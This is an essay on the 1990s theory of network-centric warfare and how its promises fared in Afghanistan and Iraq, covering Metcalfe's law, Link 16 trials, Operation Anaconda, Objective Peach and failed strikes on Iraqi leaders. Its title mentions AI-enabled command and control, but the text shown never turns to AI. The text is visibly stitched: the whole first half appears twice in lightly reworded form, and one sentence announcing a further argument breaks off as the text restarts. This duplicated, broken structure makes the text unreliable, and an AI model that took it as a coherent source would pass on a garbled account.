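# Network-centric warfare as a warning about AI-enabled command and control

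## What network-centric warfare promised

In the second half of the 1990s, American officers and defence officials developed network-centric warfare, a theory of how armed forces should fight. It holds that connecting a force's sensors, commanders and weapons in one network increases its combat power, because the force can then turn an advantage in information into an advantage in fighting. The theory guided Pentagon policy for much of the following decade.

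Network-centric warfare concerns command and control (C2), the people, procedures and systems by which commanders decide what forces do and direct them in doing it. A brigade headquarters, with its radios, maps and routine for issuing orders, is a C2 system. Commanders are uncertain about their own units, the enemy and what has just happened, and soldiers call this uncertainty the fog of war. Proponents of network-centric warfare hoped that cheap computing and fast communications would reduce it, perhaps greatly.

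### The Gulf War and the system of systems

Much of the confidence came from the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition bombed Iraq's forces for nearly six weeks, then drove them out of Kuwait in a 100-hour ground campaign with few losses of its own. The National War College's *A Current Revolution in Military Affairs*, a course syllabus for officers, lists stealth, precision-guided munitions and better collection and distribution of information as what was new in that war. The strategist Colin Gray says that by 1993 at the latest, Andrew Marshall and his Office of Net Assessment in the Pentagon had brought into public debate the idea of a "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), the thesis that precision weapons and information technology were transforming war.

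The Gulf War was weak evidence of what sensors and precision weapons could do, because it was a single, unusual war fought under close to ideal conditions for them. Gentry (2002) points out in *Doomed to Fail* that Iraq let its enemies assemble for six months without attacking them, ceded control of the air, and then left much of its armour in fixed positions on flat, barren ground.

Admiral William Owens, who became vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1994, turned the thesis into a programme. The services had bought sensors, communications and precision weapons separately, and Owens wanted to join them into a "system of systems". A commander could then see everything of military importance, at any hour and in any weather, inside a box 200 miles square, about the area of Kentucky. In Nextgov's *Owens makes rich career in integration* (1997), Owens suggested that such a view would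 also deter other countries, which might think twice about an arms build-up if Americans could see their equipment like targets at a carnival. The strategist Edward Luttwak traces the idea of such a system to the "Reconnaissance-Strike System" of Marshal Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, who lacked the computers to carry it out.

### The article, the book and the causal chain

Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser on the Joint Staff, gave the theory its name and its best-known statement. Their article *Network Centric Warfare* (1998), published in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, argued that the military should shift its attention from the platform (the individual ship, aircraft or tank) to the network connecting platforms. Garstka then wrote a book with David Alberts and Frederick Stein, also called *Network Centric Warfare* (1999),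 which defines the concept as a way of operating that uses "information superiority" to generate combat power. Information superiority means, roughly, knowing more than the enemy, and knowing it sooner, but only if the military can use what it knows.

The argument has a definite structure. The shortest version is in the Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, a Pentagon booklet of January 2005:

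1. A well-networked force shares information better.
2. Sharing improves the information and gives everyone a common picture of the situation.
3. The common picture lets units collaborate and synchronise themselves, and lets commanders act faster.
4. These gains together raise mission effectiveness "dramatically".

The chain combines claims about speed (staffs and weapons work faster), understanding (commanders grasp what is really happening) and victory. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the others.

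Few people dispute that a network helps people share information if it reaches everyone, its equipment is compatible and it keeps working in a fight. But Alberts and his co-authors themselves expected shortages of bandwidth, especially over the "stubborn last mile" to units in the field. Gentry later cited an estimate that some $36 billion of planned purchases would not work properly with other systems.

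The claim that sharing information produces a better picture is strongest for physical objects. The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability pools radar data from several ships and aircraft. Any one radar may lose an incoming aircraft, but combining returns from different angles produces a more continuous track, good enough for one ship to fire using another's data. Extending this to war in general requires assuming that sensors can collect what matters and that people looking at the same screen will interpret it the same way. In *The Implications of Network-Centric Warfare for United States and Multinational Military Operations*, a Naval War College paper, Kamradt and MacDonald (1998) doubted the first assumption. They wrote that sensors can rarely reveal what an enemy intends, and that sensor output is only data until trained analysts have worked on it.

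Network-centric warfare also promised "self-synchronisation", in which units use the shared picture and the commander's intent to coordinate with one another without detailed orders from above. A related promise was "speed of command", the rapid conversion of better information into action. *Network-Centric Warfare* (Smith, 2001) explains the reasoning. In a traditional operation, units plan, assemble, strike together and pause to plan again, so the slowest unit sets the pace for all. Cebrowski drew this as a staircase and counted the flat part of each step as lost combat power. If every unit knew the situation and could act when ready, the pauses would disappear and the staircase would become a slope.

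For that to happen, junior officers must understand what their commander wants, senior officers must leave them alone, and the force must be physically able to go faster. Smith's own example shows how much depends on that last condition. In a 1997 demonstration, the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* flew four times as many sorties over four days. It had only a rudimentary network, but it also had extra pilots, a new cycle of flight-deck operations and missile ships nearby to take over air defence.

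The final step, to mission effectiveness, assumes that faster and better-aimed blows will break the enemy's ability or will to fight. Smith describes this in terms of the "OODA loop" of the Air Force colonel John Boyd, the cycle in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. A blow at the right moment forces the enemy to start the cycle again. At Midway in 1942, American torpedo planes did little damage, but they arrived as the Japanese were rearming their aircraft for a change of target, and the dive-bombers that followed caught the carriers with planes and bombs on deck. Smith admits that this success owed much to luck, and that intelligence will not reliably yield the knowledge needed to repeat it. He suggests compensating for the missing knowledge by striking more often, which makes it likelier that some blow will land at the right time but does not clear the fog of war.

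### Wal-Mart and Metcalfe's law

No army had yet fought this way, so the confidence in these links came largely from business. Kamradt and MacDonald summarise the hypothesis as the belief that changes in how Americans make wealth would carry over to how they make war.

Wal-Mart was the model case. Alberts and his co-authors describe how the retailer recorded about 90 million transactions a week at its checkout scanners and passed the data straight to suppliers, who adjusted production and deliveries themselves. Wal-Mart no longer needed its central purchasing department, the commercial equivalent of removing a layer of command. Some estimates put its distribution costs below 3 percent of sales, compared with 4.5 to 5 percent for competitors. The comparison was already current in the Pentagon. Munro (1997), in *Just-in-Time Warfare*, reported that a top defence official had urged the military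 to supply its forces the way Wal-Mart supplies its stores.

The idea of "lock-out" also came from business. A firm that gets ahead early in a networked market can shut its rivals out for good, as VHS videotape did to Betamax. Cebrowski and Garstka expected speed of command to do the same to an enemy, closing off each option before the enemy could use it. The analogy is weak because an enemy has reason to disguise what it is doing, which shoppers do not. An enemy that has lost a conventional war can also fight on as a guerrilla force, and a firm that has lost its market has no similar option.

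The mathematical support was Metcalfe's law, named after Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet. It states that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of nodes, meaning the people or machines connected to it. The reason is that *N* nodes have *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible links between them. Ten nodes have 10 × 9 / 2 = 45. A hundred nodes have 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950. Ten times the nodes gives 110 times the links. (Alberts and his co-authors count each direction separately, which doubles the figures, and they call the growth exponential, though it is only quadratic.)

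This arithmetic counts possible conversations, regardless of whether anyone has something useful to say or time to listen. Suppose every unit sends every other unit one message an hour. In the ten-node network, a headquarters receives nine messages an hour, one every six or seven minutes. In the hundred-node network, it receives 99, one every 36 seconds, and has no more officers to read them. The messages also aren't independent. If a patrol mistakes a bus for a missile launcher and reports it to everyone, headquarters can hear the same error from several units and take it as confirmation.

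In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, T. X. Hammes offered a pessimistic corollary to Metcalfe's law. He suspected that a system's complexity grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Going from ten nodes to a hundred would then multiply the network's power by 100 and its complexity by 1,000. Hammes had no measurements to support this, and nobody had measured Metcalfe's law on an army either.

### A modest claim and a strong one

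Proponents used the same vocabulary for two different promises. The modest one is that forces fight better with a network than the same forces would without one. The National Academies' *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) stays close to this and describes the promise as quicker reactions and better decisions. *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age*, which shares its title with a lecture Cebrowski gave in 1999, is more modest still. It treats network-centric warfare as a tool that, whatever the question, is "neither the answer nor the plan" for finding the answer.

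The strong promise of network-centric warfare was that it would lift the fog of war and make wars short and cheap. Owens made this promise with the 200-mile box, and Cebrowski made it before Congress. In *Statement of Vice Admiral A. K. Cebrowski* (1997), Cebrowski analysed three ways of using a missile that homes in on air-defence radars: with existing systems, with modern digital equipment, and with a network linking it to other weapons. The networked version destroyed the most targets and destroyed them earliest. Cebrowski concluded, "These rates of change stop wars." But the analysis covered only radars and missile launchers, and it provides no evidence about whether a government that has lost its radars will give up.

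Alberts and his co-authors are harder to classify because they made both promises. They warn that network-centric warfare is no panacea, but they also write that advances in technology "promise to reduce the fog and friction of war" so far that restricting the flow of information will no longer make sense. Information superiority, they write, promises to end operations sooner and at lower cost. They suggest that better shared awareness could avert another Mogadishu, the 1993 battle in Somalia that killed 18 American soldiers.

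### The critics and the "NCW Myths"

Hammes, a Marine colonel, attacked the strong claim almost as soon as it appeared. He argued that a business model assumes rational decisions but war is emotional, and that no calculation of gain explains why the powers fought on after the stalemate of 1916. His more damaging point is that an enemy can decline to compete. In the crisis of February 1998, Saddam Hussein faced overwhelming conventional force. He dispersed his troops, prepared to absorb the attack and negotiated at the last moment, which moved the contest to the United Nations, where American sensors and missiles were of little use. Speed may not help against such an enemy either. Israel could react faster than its opponents in Lebanon in 1982 and in the Palestinian Intifada, but they prolonged the fight until Israeli political will ran down.

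Alberts and his co-authors answered objections of this kind in a chapter called "NCW Myths". They conceded that it was a "dangerous oversimplification" to say that what is good for business is good for the Defense Department, but insisted that ignoring commercial experience would be just as wrong. They replied that a network lets a commander go faster when speed helps, without forcing anyone to hurry when it does harm. They accepted that war will always have fog and that predicting human behaviour was well beyond the state of the art. But they argued that a near-real-time picture of things that move or emit signals would still reduce uncertainty, and that even with poor information, units that share what they know and do not know are better off than units in "isolated ignorance".

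That last reply is a good defence of the modest claim, but it does little to help a commander whose enemy does not move in vehicles and emits few signals. Hammes had made the same point about Mogadishu, where fighters blended into the population and American sensors could not see inside the buildings.

Gentry, a retired Army Reserve officer who worked as an analyst at the MITRE Corporation, also criticized the network itself, arguing that the Pentagon was building its plans on systems that failed even in peacetime. In January 2000 a breakdown virtually shut the headquarters of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, for more than three days, with no enemy involved. About 95 percent of military communications ran over commercial networks. A Russian firm was selling a jammer for GPS, the satellite system that guides most precision munitions, for under $4,000.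 Hills, forests, cloud and deception had regularly foiled American sensors over Yugoslavia in 1999. Gentry concluded that a weak opponent might do well to fight a war of attrition against the richest country in the world, using cheap decoys to make it waste its few expensive weapons.

The "Myths" chapter, published three years before Gentry's article, also discusses vulnerability. It concedes that "nobody knows" whether networking would make American forces less vulnerable. Alberts and his co-authors wanted the military to test its systems with mock information attacks before relying on them, and thought it foolish to drop the concept out of worry. This position is reasonable, but it leaves the theory's first link unproven.

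Kamradt and MacDonald, and Hammes as well, raised one further argument, which I find no answer to in the chapter.

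## What network-centric warfare promised

Network-centric warfare is a theory of how armed forces should fight, which American officers and defence officials developed in the second half of the 1990s. According to the theory, a force gains combat power when its sensors, commanders and weapons share one network, because it can then use its information advantage to fight more effectively. The theory guided Pentagon policy for much of the following decade.

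Its subject is command and control (C2), meaning the people, procedures and systems that commanders use to decide what forces do and to direct them. A brigade headquarters, with its radios, maps and routine for issuing orders, is a C2 system. Commanders are uncertain about their own units, the enemy and what has just happened, and soldiers call this uncertainty the fog of war. Proponents of network-centric warfare hoped that cheap computing and fast communications would reduce it, perhaps a great deal.

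### The Gulf War and the system of systems

Much of the confidence came from the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition bombed Iraq's forces for nearly six weeks, then drove them out of Kuwait in a 100-hour ground campaign, with few losses of its own. *A Current Revolution in Military Affairs*, a National War College course syllabus, identifies stealth, precision-guided munitions and better collection and distribution of information as new in that war. The strategist Colin Gray says that by 1993 at the latest, Andrew Marshall and his Office of Net Assessment in the Pentagon had brought the idea of a "revolution in military affairs" (RMA) into public debate. The thesis was that precision weapons and information technology were transforming war.

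The 1991 Gulf War was thin evidence of what sensors and precision weapons could do, because it was only one war and conditions were close to ideal for them. Gentry (2002) points out in *Doomed to Fail* that Iraq let its enemies assemble unmolested for six months, ceded control of the air, and left much of its armour in fixed positions on flat, barren ground.

Admiral William Owens, who became vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1994, turned the thesis into a programme. He wanted to join the sensors, communications and precision weapons that the services had bought separately into a "system of systems". A commander would see everything of military importance, at any hour and in any weather, inside a box 200 miles on each side, about the area of Kentucky. In Nextgov's *Owens makes rich career in integration* (1997), Owens suggested that such a view would also deter, since a country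 might reconsider an arms build-up if Americans could see its equipment like targets at a carnival. Edward Luttwak, another strategist, traces the idea to the "Reconnaissance-Strike System" of Marshal Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, who had the ideas but lacked the computers.

### The article, the book and the causal chain

The best-known statement of the theory is *Network Centric Warfare* (1998), an article by Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser on the Joint Staff, in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. It argued that the military should shift its attention from the platform (the individual ship, aircraft or tank) to the network connecting platforms. Garstka then wrote a book with David Alberts and Frederick Stein, also called *Network Centric Warfare* (1999), which defines the concept as a way of operating that uses "information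 superiority" to generate combat power. Information superiority means, roughly, knowing more than the enemy, sooner, and being able to use it. Better information that nobody can use does not count under the book's definition.

The argument has a definite structure. Its shortest version is in the Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, a Pentagon booklet of January 2005:

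1. A well-networked force shares information better.
2. Sharing improves the information and gives everyone a common picture of the situation.
3. The common picture lets units collaborate and synchronise themselves, and lets commanders act faster.
4. These gains together raise mission effectiveness "dramatically".

The chain combines claims about speed (staffs and weapons work faster), understanding (commanders grasp what is going on), and victory. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

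Few people would dispute that networks help people share information, provided the network reaches everyone, its equipment is compatible and it keeps working in combat. Those conditions could not be assumed. Alberts and colleagues themselves expected bandwidth shortages, especially over the "stubborn last mile" to units in the field. Gentry later cited an estimate that about $36 billion of planned purchases would not work properly with other systems.

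The claim that sharing information produces a better picture is strongest when the information is about physical objects. The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability pools radar data from several ships and aircraft. Each radar sees an incoming aircraft from its own angle and may lose it, but the pooled data produce a more continuous track, good enough for one ship to fire using another's data. Extending this claim to war in general assumes that sensors can collect what matters and that people looking at the same screen will interpret it the same way. Kamradt and MacDonald (1998) doubted the first assumption in *The Implications of Network-Centric Warfare for United States and Multinational Military Operations*, a Naval War College paper. They wrote that technology can rarely reveal what an enemy intends, and that its output is only data until trained analysts have worked on it.

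Network-centric warfare also promised "self-synchronisation", in which units use the shared picture and the commander's intent to coordinate with one another without detailed orders from above. A related promise was "speed of command", which means quickly turning better information into action. Smith (2001) explains in *Network-Centric Warfare* that units in a traditional operation plan, assemble, strike together and pause to plan again, so the slowest unit sets the pace for all. Cebrowski drew this as a staircase and marked the lost combat power on it. If every unit knew the situation and could act when ready, the staircase would become a slope.

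For that to happen, junior officers must understand what their commander wants, senior officers must not interfere, and the force must be physically able to go faster. Smith's example shows how much depends on physical capacity. In a 1997 demonstration, the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* flew four times as many sorties over four days. It had only a rudimentary network, but it had extra pilots, a new cycle of flight-deck operations and missile ships nearby to take over air defence.

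The final step, to mission effectiveness, depends on the assumption that faster and better-aimed blows will break the enemy's ability or will to fight. Smith describes this in terms of the "OODA loop" of the Air Force colonel John Boyd, the cycle in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. A blow at the right moment forces the enemy to start the cycle again. At Midway in 1942, American torpedo planes did little damage, but they arrived while the Japanese were rearming their aircraft for a change of target, and the dive-bombers that followed caught the carriers with their decks full of planes and bombs. Smith admits that this success owed much to luck, and that intelligence will not reliably yield the knowledge needed to repeat it. One remedy he suggests is to strike more often, so that some blow is likelier to land at the right time, but this only compensates for a lack of understanding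 and does not provide it.

### Wal-Mart and Metcalfe's law

No army had yet fought this way, and the confidence in these links came largely from business. Kamradt and MacDonald summarise the hypothesis as the belief that many changes in how Americans make wealth would carry over to how they make war.

Wal-Mart was the model case for network-centric warfare. Alberts and colleagues describe how its checkout scanners recorded about 90 million transactions a week and how the company sent the data directly to suppliers, who adjusted production and deliveries themselves. Wal-Mart no longer needed its central purchasing department, the commercial equivalent of removing a layer of command. Some estimates put its distribution costs below 3 percent of sales, against 4.5 to 5 percent for competitors. The comparison was already current in the Pentagon, where, *Just-in-Time Warfare* (Munro 1997) reported,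 a top defence official had urged the military to use networks for supply as Wal-Mart does with its stores.

The idea of "lock-out" also came from business. In some markets, a firm that gets ahead early can shut its rivals out for good, as VHS videotape did to Betamax. Cebrowski and Garstka expected speed of command to do the same to an enemy, closing off each option before the enemy could use it. The analogy is weak because an enemy, unlike a shopper, may disguise its actions to mislead its opponent and, unlike a firm that has lost its market, can turn to guerrilla warfare.

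The mathematical support was Metcalfe's law, named after Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet. It states that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of nodes, meaning the people or machines connected to it. The reason is that *N* nodes have *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible links between them. Ten nodes have 10 × 9 / 2 = 45. A hundred nodes have 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950. Ten times the nodes gives 110 times the links. (Alberts and colleagues count each direction separately, which doubles the figures, and they call the growth exponential, though it is only quadratic.)

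This arithmetic counts possible conversations, regardless of whether anyone has something useful to say or time to listen. Suppose every unit sends every other unit one message an hour. In the ten-node network, a headquarters receives nine messages an hour, or one every six or seven minutes. In the hundred-node network, it receives 99, or one every 36 seconds, with no more officers to read them. The messages also aren't independent. If a patrol mistakes a bus for a missile launcher and reports it to everyone, headquarters can receive the same mistake from several units and take it for confirmation.

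In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, T. X. Hammes added a pessimistic corollary to Metcalfe's law. He suspected that a system's complexity grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Going from ten nodes to a hundred would then multiply the network's power by 100 under Metcalfe's law, but its complexity by 1,000. Hammes had no measurements to support his rule, and nobody had measured Metcalfe's law on an army either.

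### A modest claim and a strong one

Proponents used the same vocabulary for two different promises. The modest one is that networked forces fight better than the same forces without a network. The National Academies' *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) describes a similar promise of quicker reactions and better decisions. *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age*, which shares its title with a lecture Cebrowski gave in 1999, is more modest still. It treats network-centric warfare as a tool that is "neither the answer nor the plan" for finding an answer, whatever the question.

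The strong version of the promise was that the fog of war would lift and wars would become short and cheap. Owens made the first claim with the 200-mile box, and Cebrowski made the second before Congress. *Statement of Vice Admiral A. K. Cebrowski* (1997) presented an analysis of three ways of using a missile that homes in on air-defence radars: with existing systems, with modern digital equipment, and with a network linking it to other weapons. The networked version destroyed the most targets and got its results earliest. "These rates of change stop wars," Cebrowski concluded. But the analysis covered only air defences and gives no evidence on whether a government that has lost its radars will give up.

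Alberts and colleagues are harder to classify because they made both promises. They warn that network-centric warfare is no panacea. But they also write that advances in technology "promise to reduce the fog and friction of war" so much that restricting the flow of information will no longer make sense. Information superiority, they write, promises to end operations sooner and at lower cost. They suggest that better shared awareness could avert another Mogadishu, the 1993 battle in Somalia that killed 18 American soldiers.

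### The critics and the "NCW Myths"

Hammes, a Marine colonel, attacked the strong claim almost as soon as it appeared. He argued that a business model assumes rational decisions but war is emotional, since no calculation of gain explains why the powers fought on after the stalemate of 1916. His more damaging point is that an enemy can decline to compete. In the crisis of February 1998, Saddam Hussein faced overwhelming conventional force. He dispersed his troops, prepared to absorb the attack and then agreed to inspections at the last moment, which moved the contest to the United Nations, where American sensors and missiles counted for little. Opponents could also decline to compete on speed. Israel could react faster than its opponents in Lebanon in 1982 and in the Palestinian Intifada, but they prolonged the fight until Israeli political will ran down.

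Alberts and colleagues answered objections of this kind in a chapter called "NCW Myths". They conceded that it was a "dangerous oversimplification" to say that what is good for business is good for the Defense Department, but said it would be just as wrong to ignore commercial experience. They replied that a network lets a commander go faster when speed helps and does not force anyone to hurry when it does harm. They accepted that the fog of war would never disappear and that predicting human behaviour was well beyond the state of the art. But they argued that a near-real-time picture of things that move or emit signals would still reduce uncertainty, and that even with poor information, units that share what they know and do not know are better off than units in "isolated ignorance".

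That last reply is a good defence of the modest claim, but it is little help to a commander whose enemy doesn't travel in vehicles and emits few signals. Hammes had made that complaint about Mogadishu, where fighters blended into the population and American sensors could not see inside the buildings.

Gentry, a retired Army Reserve officer who worked as an analyst at the MITRE Corporation, criticized the network itself, arguing that the Pentagon was basing its plans on systems that failed even in peacetime. In January 2000 a breakdown virtually shut down the headquarters of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, for more than three days. About 95 percent of military communications ran over commercial networks. A Russian firm was selling a jammer for GPS, the satellite system that guides most precision munitions, for under $4,000. Gentry concluded that a weak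 opponent might do well to hide its forces, draw scarce precision weapons onto low-value targets, and so fight a war of attrition against the richest country in the world.

Three years earlier, Alberts and colleagues had asked whether networking would make American forces less vulnerable, and answered, "The truth is that nobody knows." They wanted the military to test its systems with mock information attacks, and thought it foolish to drop the concept out of worry. This is reasonable, but it leaves the first link in the chain unproven.

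Hammes, like Kamradt and MacDonald, also objected that a force that trains for near-perfect information is heading for disaster if it doesn't get it, while a force that trains for chaos can treat whatever it learns as a bonus. Alberts and colleagues come closest to a reply when they insist that networks bring gains only if organisation and doctrine change with them. On that view, a military that hedges by keeping its old habits would never get those gains. Both sides have a point, and the choice between them depends on how often one expects the information to fail.

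### From theory to policy

Donald Rumsfeld became Secretary of Defense in 2001, and his programme of "transformation" aimed to rebuild the forces around speed, precision and networks. Cebrowski, by then retired from the Navy, directed the new Office of Force Transformation, which promoted the programme. Rumsfeld's planning guidance of April 2003 called for "network-centric, distributed forces capable of rapid decision superiority". Decision superiority means making better decisions faster than the enemy can respond.

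At least one critic later worked for Cebrowski. Thomas Barnett of the Naval War College had answered the 1998 article with "The Seven Deadly Sins of Network-Centric Warfare". According to AFCEA, an association for military communications, he asked how the theory would fare against near-equal opponents and in operations other than war. In *Planning a Revolution*, Cebrowski (2003) introduced Barnett as his assistant for strategic futures and credited him with much of the material.

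In his foreword to the 2005 booklet, Cebrowski writes that the network is only an enabler and that what counts is how people behave when they have one. The Office of Force Transformation also describes the four-step chain as a "working hypothesis". Yet the booklet puts network-centric warfare "at the very center of force transformation" and lays down principles for how a networked force organises, trains and operates, the first of which is to fight first for information superiority. It extends the theory to every level of war, and to stability and peacekeeping operations as well as major combat. Cebrowski pointed to the campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq as evidence.

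## How the promises fared in Afghanistan and Iraq

The record of the two wars mostly supports the modest promise that networked forces would fight better. It is much less favorable to the strong promise that they would see the battlefield clearly and win quickly and easily. Cebrowski's office sponsored some of the main studies of the modest promise, so their design deserves as much attention as their results.

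### Fighters with and without a data link

The cleanest evidence comes from training. In the mid-1990s the US Air Force flew more than 12,000 sorties of mock combat to compare two kinds of F-15 fighter. One had only voice radio. The other also had Link 16, a data link that shows each pilot, on a cockpit screen, the aircraft that anyone on the network has detected. The fights ranged from two against two to eight against sixteen. A radar plane supported the F-15s every time, and the opposing side's capability did not change. RAND's Gonzales, Hollywood and colleagues (2005), in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study*, give the number of enemy aircraft "destroyed" for each F-15 lost:

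| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.6 times |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.6 times |

Part of the reason is that Link 16 can carry far more position reports than voice radio. Only one person can speak on a voice channel at a time, and controllers can pass about three aircraft positions every ten seconds. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each big enough for one position, so it can carry 1,280 in the same time. A report on a fast jet is nearly useless once it is ten seconds old. Pilots on voice radio also had to picture the fight in their heads while listening for the next report. Link 16 showed it on a screen, so wingmen who had spent almost all their time keeping track of the fight could join it. A pilot could also chase an enemy towards colleagues who were waiting with their radars off, which is self-synchronisation much as the theory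 describes it.

The result is better supported than the explanation for it. The Air Force had no data on how pilots gained awareness and made decisions during the fights, so Gonzales and colleagues relied instead on a model, two formal interviews, and conversations with four other pilots. They left the pilots' understanding out of the model. Air combat also suits a network unusually well, because nearly everything that matters is a metal object moving quickly through the sky.

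RAND also studied the Army's Stryker brigade, an infantry brigade with wheeled armoured vehicles and a full digital network. RAND estimated that in a training exercise the brigade lost about one soldier for each enemy casualty, compared with about ten for a light infantry brigade without the network. But the Stryker brigade also had its armoured vehicles, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the network. A RAND follow-up (2007) compared three units on real operations in the same part of northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005: the 101st Airborne Division, which had only limited digital communications, and then two Stryker brigades. The area was the same, but most other conditions differed. A division is several times the size of a brigade, and the insurgency grew between the first tour and the last.

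### The road to Baghdad

The 2003 invasion of Iraq was the first large test in war. The 3rd Infantry Division fought for 21 days and at one point covered an area 230 kilometres deep and 70 wide, according to an after-action report that StrategyPage reposted. Commanders could track a force so spread out largely because of Blue Force Tracker, a device that broadcasts a vehicle's satellite position and shows it on everyone else's map. At least 2,500 vehicles carried one. The device could also send text messages. In MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004), the MIT researcher Owen Cote says these became the main way of controlling units that had moved out of radio range.

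*Network Centric Warfare Case Study* (Tisserand 2006), an Army War College study for Cebrowski's office, credits such systems with helping the Army decide faster and advance "further and faster than at any previous time". For example, supply convoys with satellite trackers could receive a new route or call for medical evacuation far beyond radio range, while convoys without them ran greater risks on the same roads.

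The War College team drew on interviews and a survey of 539 officers, and Tisserand admits that the network was immature and that much of the force had no access to it. The study has no comparison force that made the same advance without trackers. The opposition was also weak: Iraq launched no air attacks, and many of its soldiers took off their uniforms and walked home. In 1991, the American army had beaten Iraqi forces even faster without Blue Force Tracker. Still, knowing where their own units were very likely helped American forces. Uncertainty about the location of friendly units is a real part of the fog of war, though it is the part that depends least on the enemy.

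The most striking increase in speed came later, in General Stanley McChrystal's special operations task force. By McChrystal's account, it carried out 18 raids in Iraq in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006. Its soldiers searched captured phones and papers and questioned prisoners immediately, so one raid could provide the target for the next, sometimes on the same night. McChrystal placed liaison officers in other agencies and held a daily video conference open to thousands of people.

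This fits the argument of Alberts and colleagues that networks help only when the organisation changes too. But it is a poor test of the network alone, because the task force acquired new habits, more surveillance aircraft and better connections together. A count of raids also measures activity rather than success in the war. In June 2006 the task force tracked down Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, and an air strike killed him, but the civil war kept getting worse. Violence fell only in the second half of 2007, after the United States had sent some 30,000 more troops and many Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda. The raids probably helped, but by then they had been running at a very high rate for a year.

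### What the sensors missed at Anaconda

In Operation Anaconda, in March 2002, American and Afghan troops attacked al-Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley in eastern Afghanistan. Conditions for surveillance were about as good as they will ever be, because commanders pointed every available system at a battlefield of ten kilometres by ten, roughly a thousandth of the area of Owens's 200-mile box.

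Biddle (2002), in *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare*, found that this effort had located fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions the Americans eventually identified. Troops discovered most of them by coming under fire. The true share may be lower still, because the count excludes positions that nobody found. Biddle, then at the Army War College, interviewed 46 soldiers, airmen and analysts and inspected the ground, but the figure rests on participants' accounts and written records, not a complete survey of the valley.

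The fighters had hidden under overhanging rock. They could send runners instead of using the radio, and from a distance they looked like any other group crossing the mountains because they wore the robes of local herdsmen. Even when they were found, bombing did not always defeat them. One command post had five craters from satellite-guided bombs around it, and its garrison was still fighting when the infantry arrived.

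The Taliban and al-Qaeda quickly learned to hide from American sensors. In October 2001 Taliban soldiers stood on ridge lines where American commandos could spot them from eight to ten kilometres away, and precision bombs destroyed them. Within weeks they were smearing their vehicles with mud as camouflage. By December, al-Qaeda defenders in culverts and burnt-out vehicles south of Kandahar went unseen until they opened fire. Biddle thinks sensors and precision weapons were crucial to the Taliban's defeat. But they worked best against opponents who didn't know how to hide, and the fighters who survived the first weeks had learned how.

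The same campaign produced one of the best stories in favour of networks. John Arquilla of the Naval Postgraduate School told MIT Technology Review about an Air Force pilot who noticed flashing lights in the mountains one night in late 2001. The pilot reported them over the radio, and a soldier who ran a web page for the special forces passed the message on. A nearby team investigated, found a Taliban convoy and called for a bomber, which arrived within minutes. This was an impressive case of self-synchronisation, because no general had to approve each step, but it depended on the Taliban travelling in trucks that could be spotted from the air.

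### Objective Peach

An Iraqi armoured force in open country should have been easier to detect than men hiding under rocks. On 2 April 2003 Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion captured a bridge over the Euphrates, codenamed Objective Peach, about 30 kilometres from Baghdad. Marcone had 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 Bradley fighting vehicles, but almost no information about the defenders. That night he received one intercepted message, according to which a single Iraqi brigade was moving south from the airport.

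At three in the morning, three Iraqi brigades attacked with 25 to 30 tanks, 70 to 80 armoured personnel carriers, artillery and between 5,000 and 10,000 men. "We got nothing until they slammed into us," Marcone told MIT Technology Review. He thought the Iraqis had done nothing special to hide. The Americans won easily, thanks to better training, firepower and air support, and to Iraqi incompetence.

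Much of the trouble came from moving the information. Walter Perry, a RAND researcher who studied the campaign, described a "digital divide" between headquarters at division level and above, which had an adequate view of the battle, and front-line commanders, who complained that theirs was terrible. The relays that carried images forward worked only when stationary, and the army was moving. One brigade's computers locked up for 10 to 12 hours at a time. In three cases Iraqis attacked vehicles that had stopped to download intelligence about the enemy. Meanwhile, commanders in Qatar and Kuwait received more information than they could process and at times stopped accepting feeds, which is consistent with the arithmetic of the hundred-node network.

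Tisserand presents the same battle as a success for network-centric warfare, because Blue Force Tracker let Marcone rearrange his units into a defence in time to meet the counterattack. The two accounts are compatible. Marcone could see his own forces very well but lacked a picture of the enemy, and providing one was the more ambitious part of the promise.

Cebrowski granted that some units had gone without information they needed, but pointed to the air war as evidence of success. More than half of the sorties took off without a target and received one in flight, whereas earlier pilots had waited hours to attack a target after it was discovered. During a sandstorm in late March, a radar plane detected a Republican Guard unit that was moving near American troops but that nobody on the ground could see, and bombers struck it through the dust. These were real gains in speed, and the sandstorm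 strike also showed an improvement in detection.

### Fifty strikes on Iraq's leaders

The air strikes on Iraq's leaders were just as fast but relied on much worse information. American forces carried out 50 of them during the invasion, planning each one quickly because the targets kept moving. Human Rights Watch's *Off Target* (2003) found that none of the 50 killed the intended person, and that the four its researchers investigated on the ground killed 42 civilians.

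The weapons were accurate enough, and investigators found that strikes on targets chosen in advance generally did little harm to civilians. The problem was locating the leaders. Drawing on press reports, Human Rights Watch concluded that American intelligence had relied heavily on the positions of satellite phones, which it could fix only to within 100 metres. A circle of that radius covers about 31,400 square metres, which in a city can include a great many homes. Even an exact position would have located only the phone, which someone other than the leader might have been holding.

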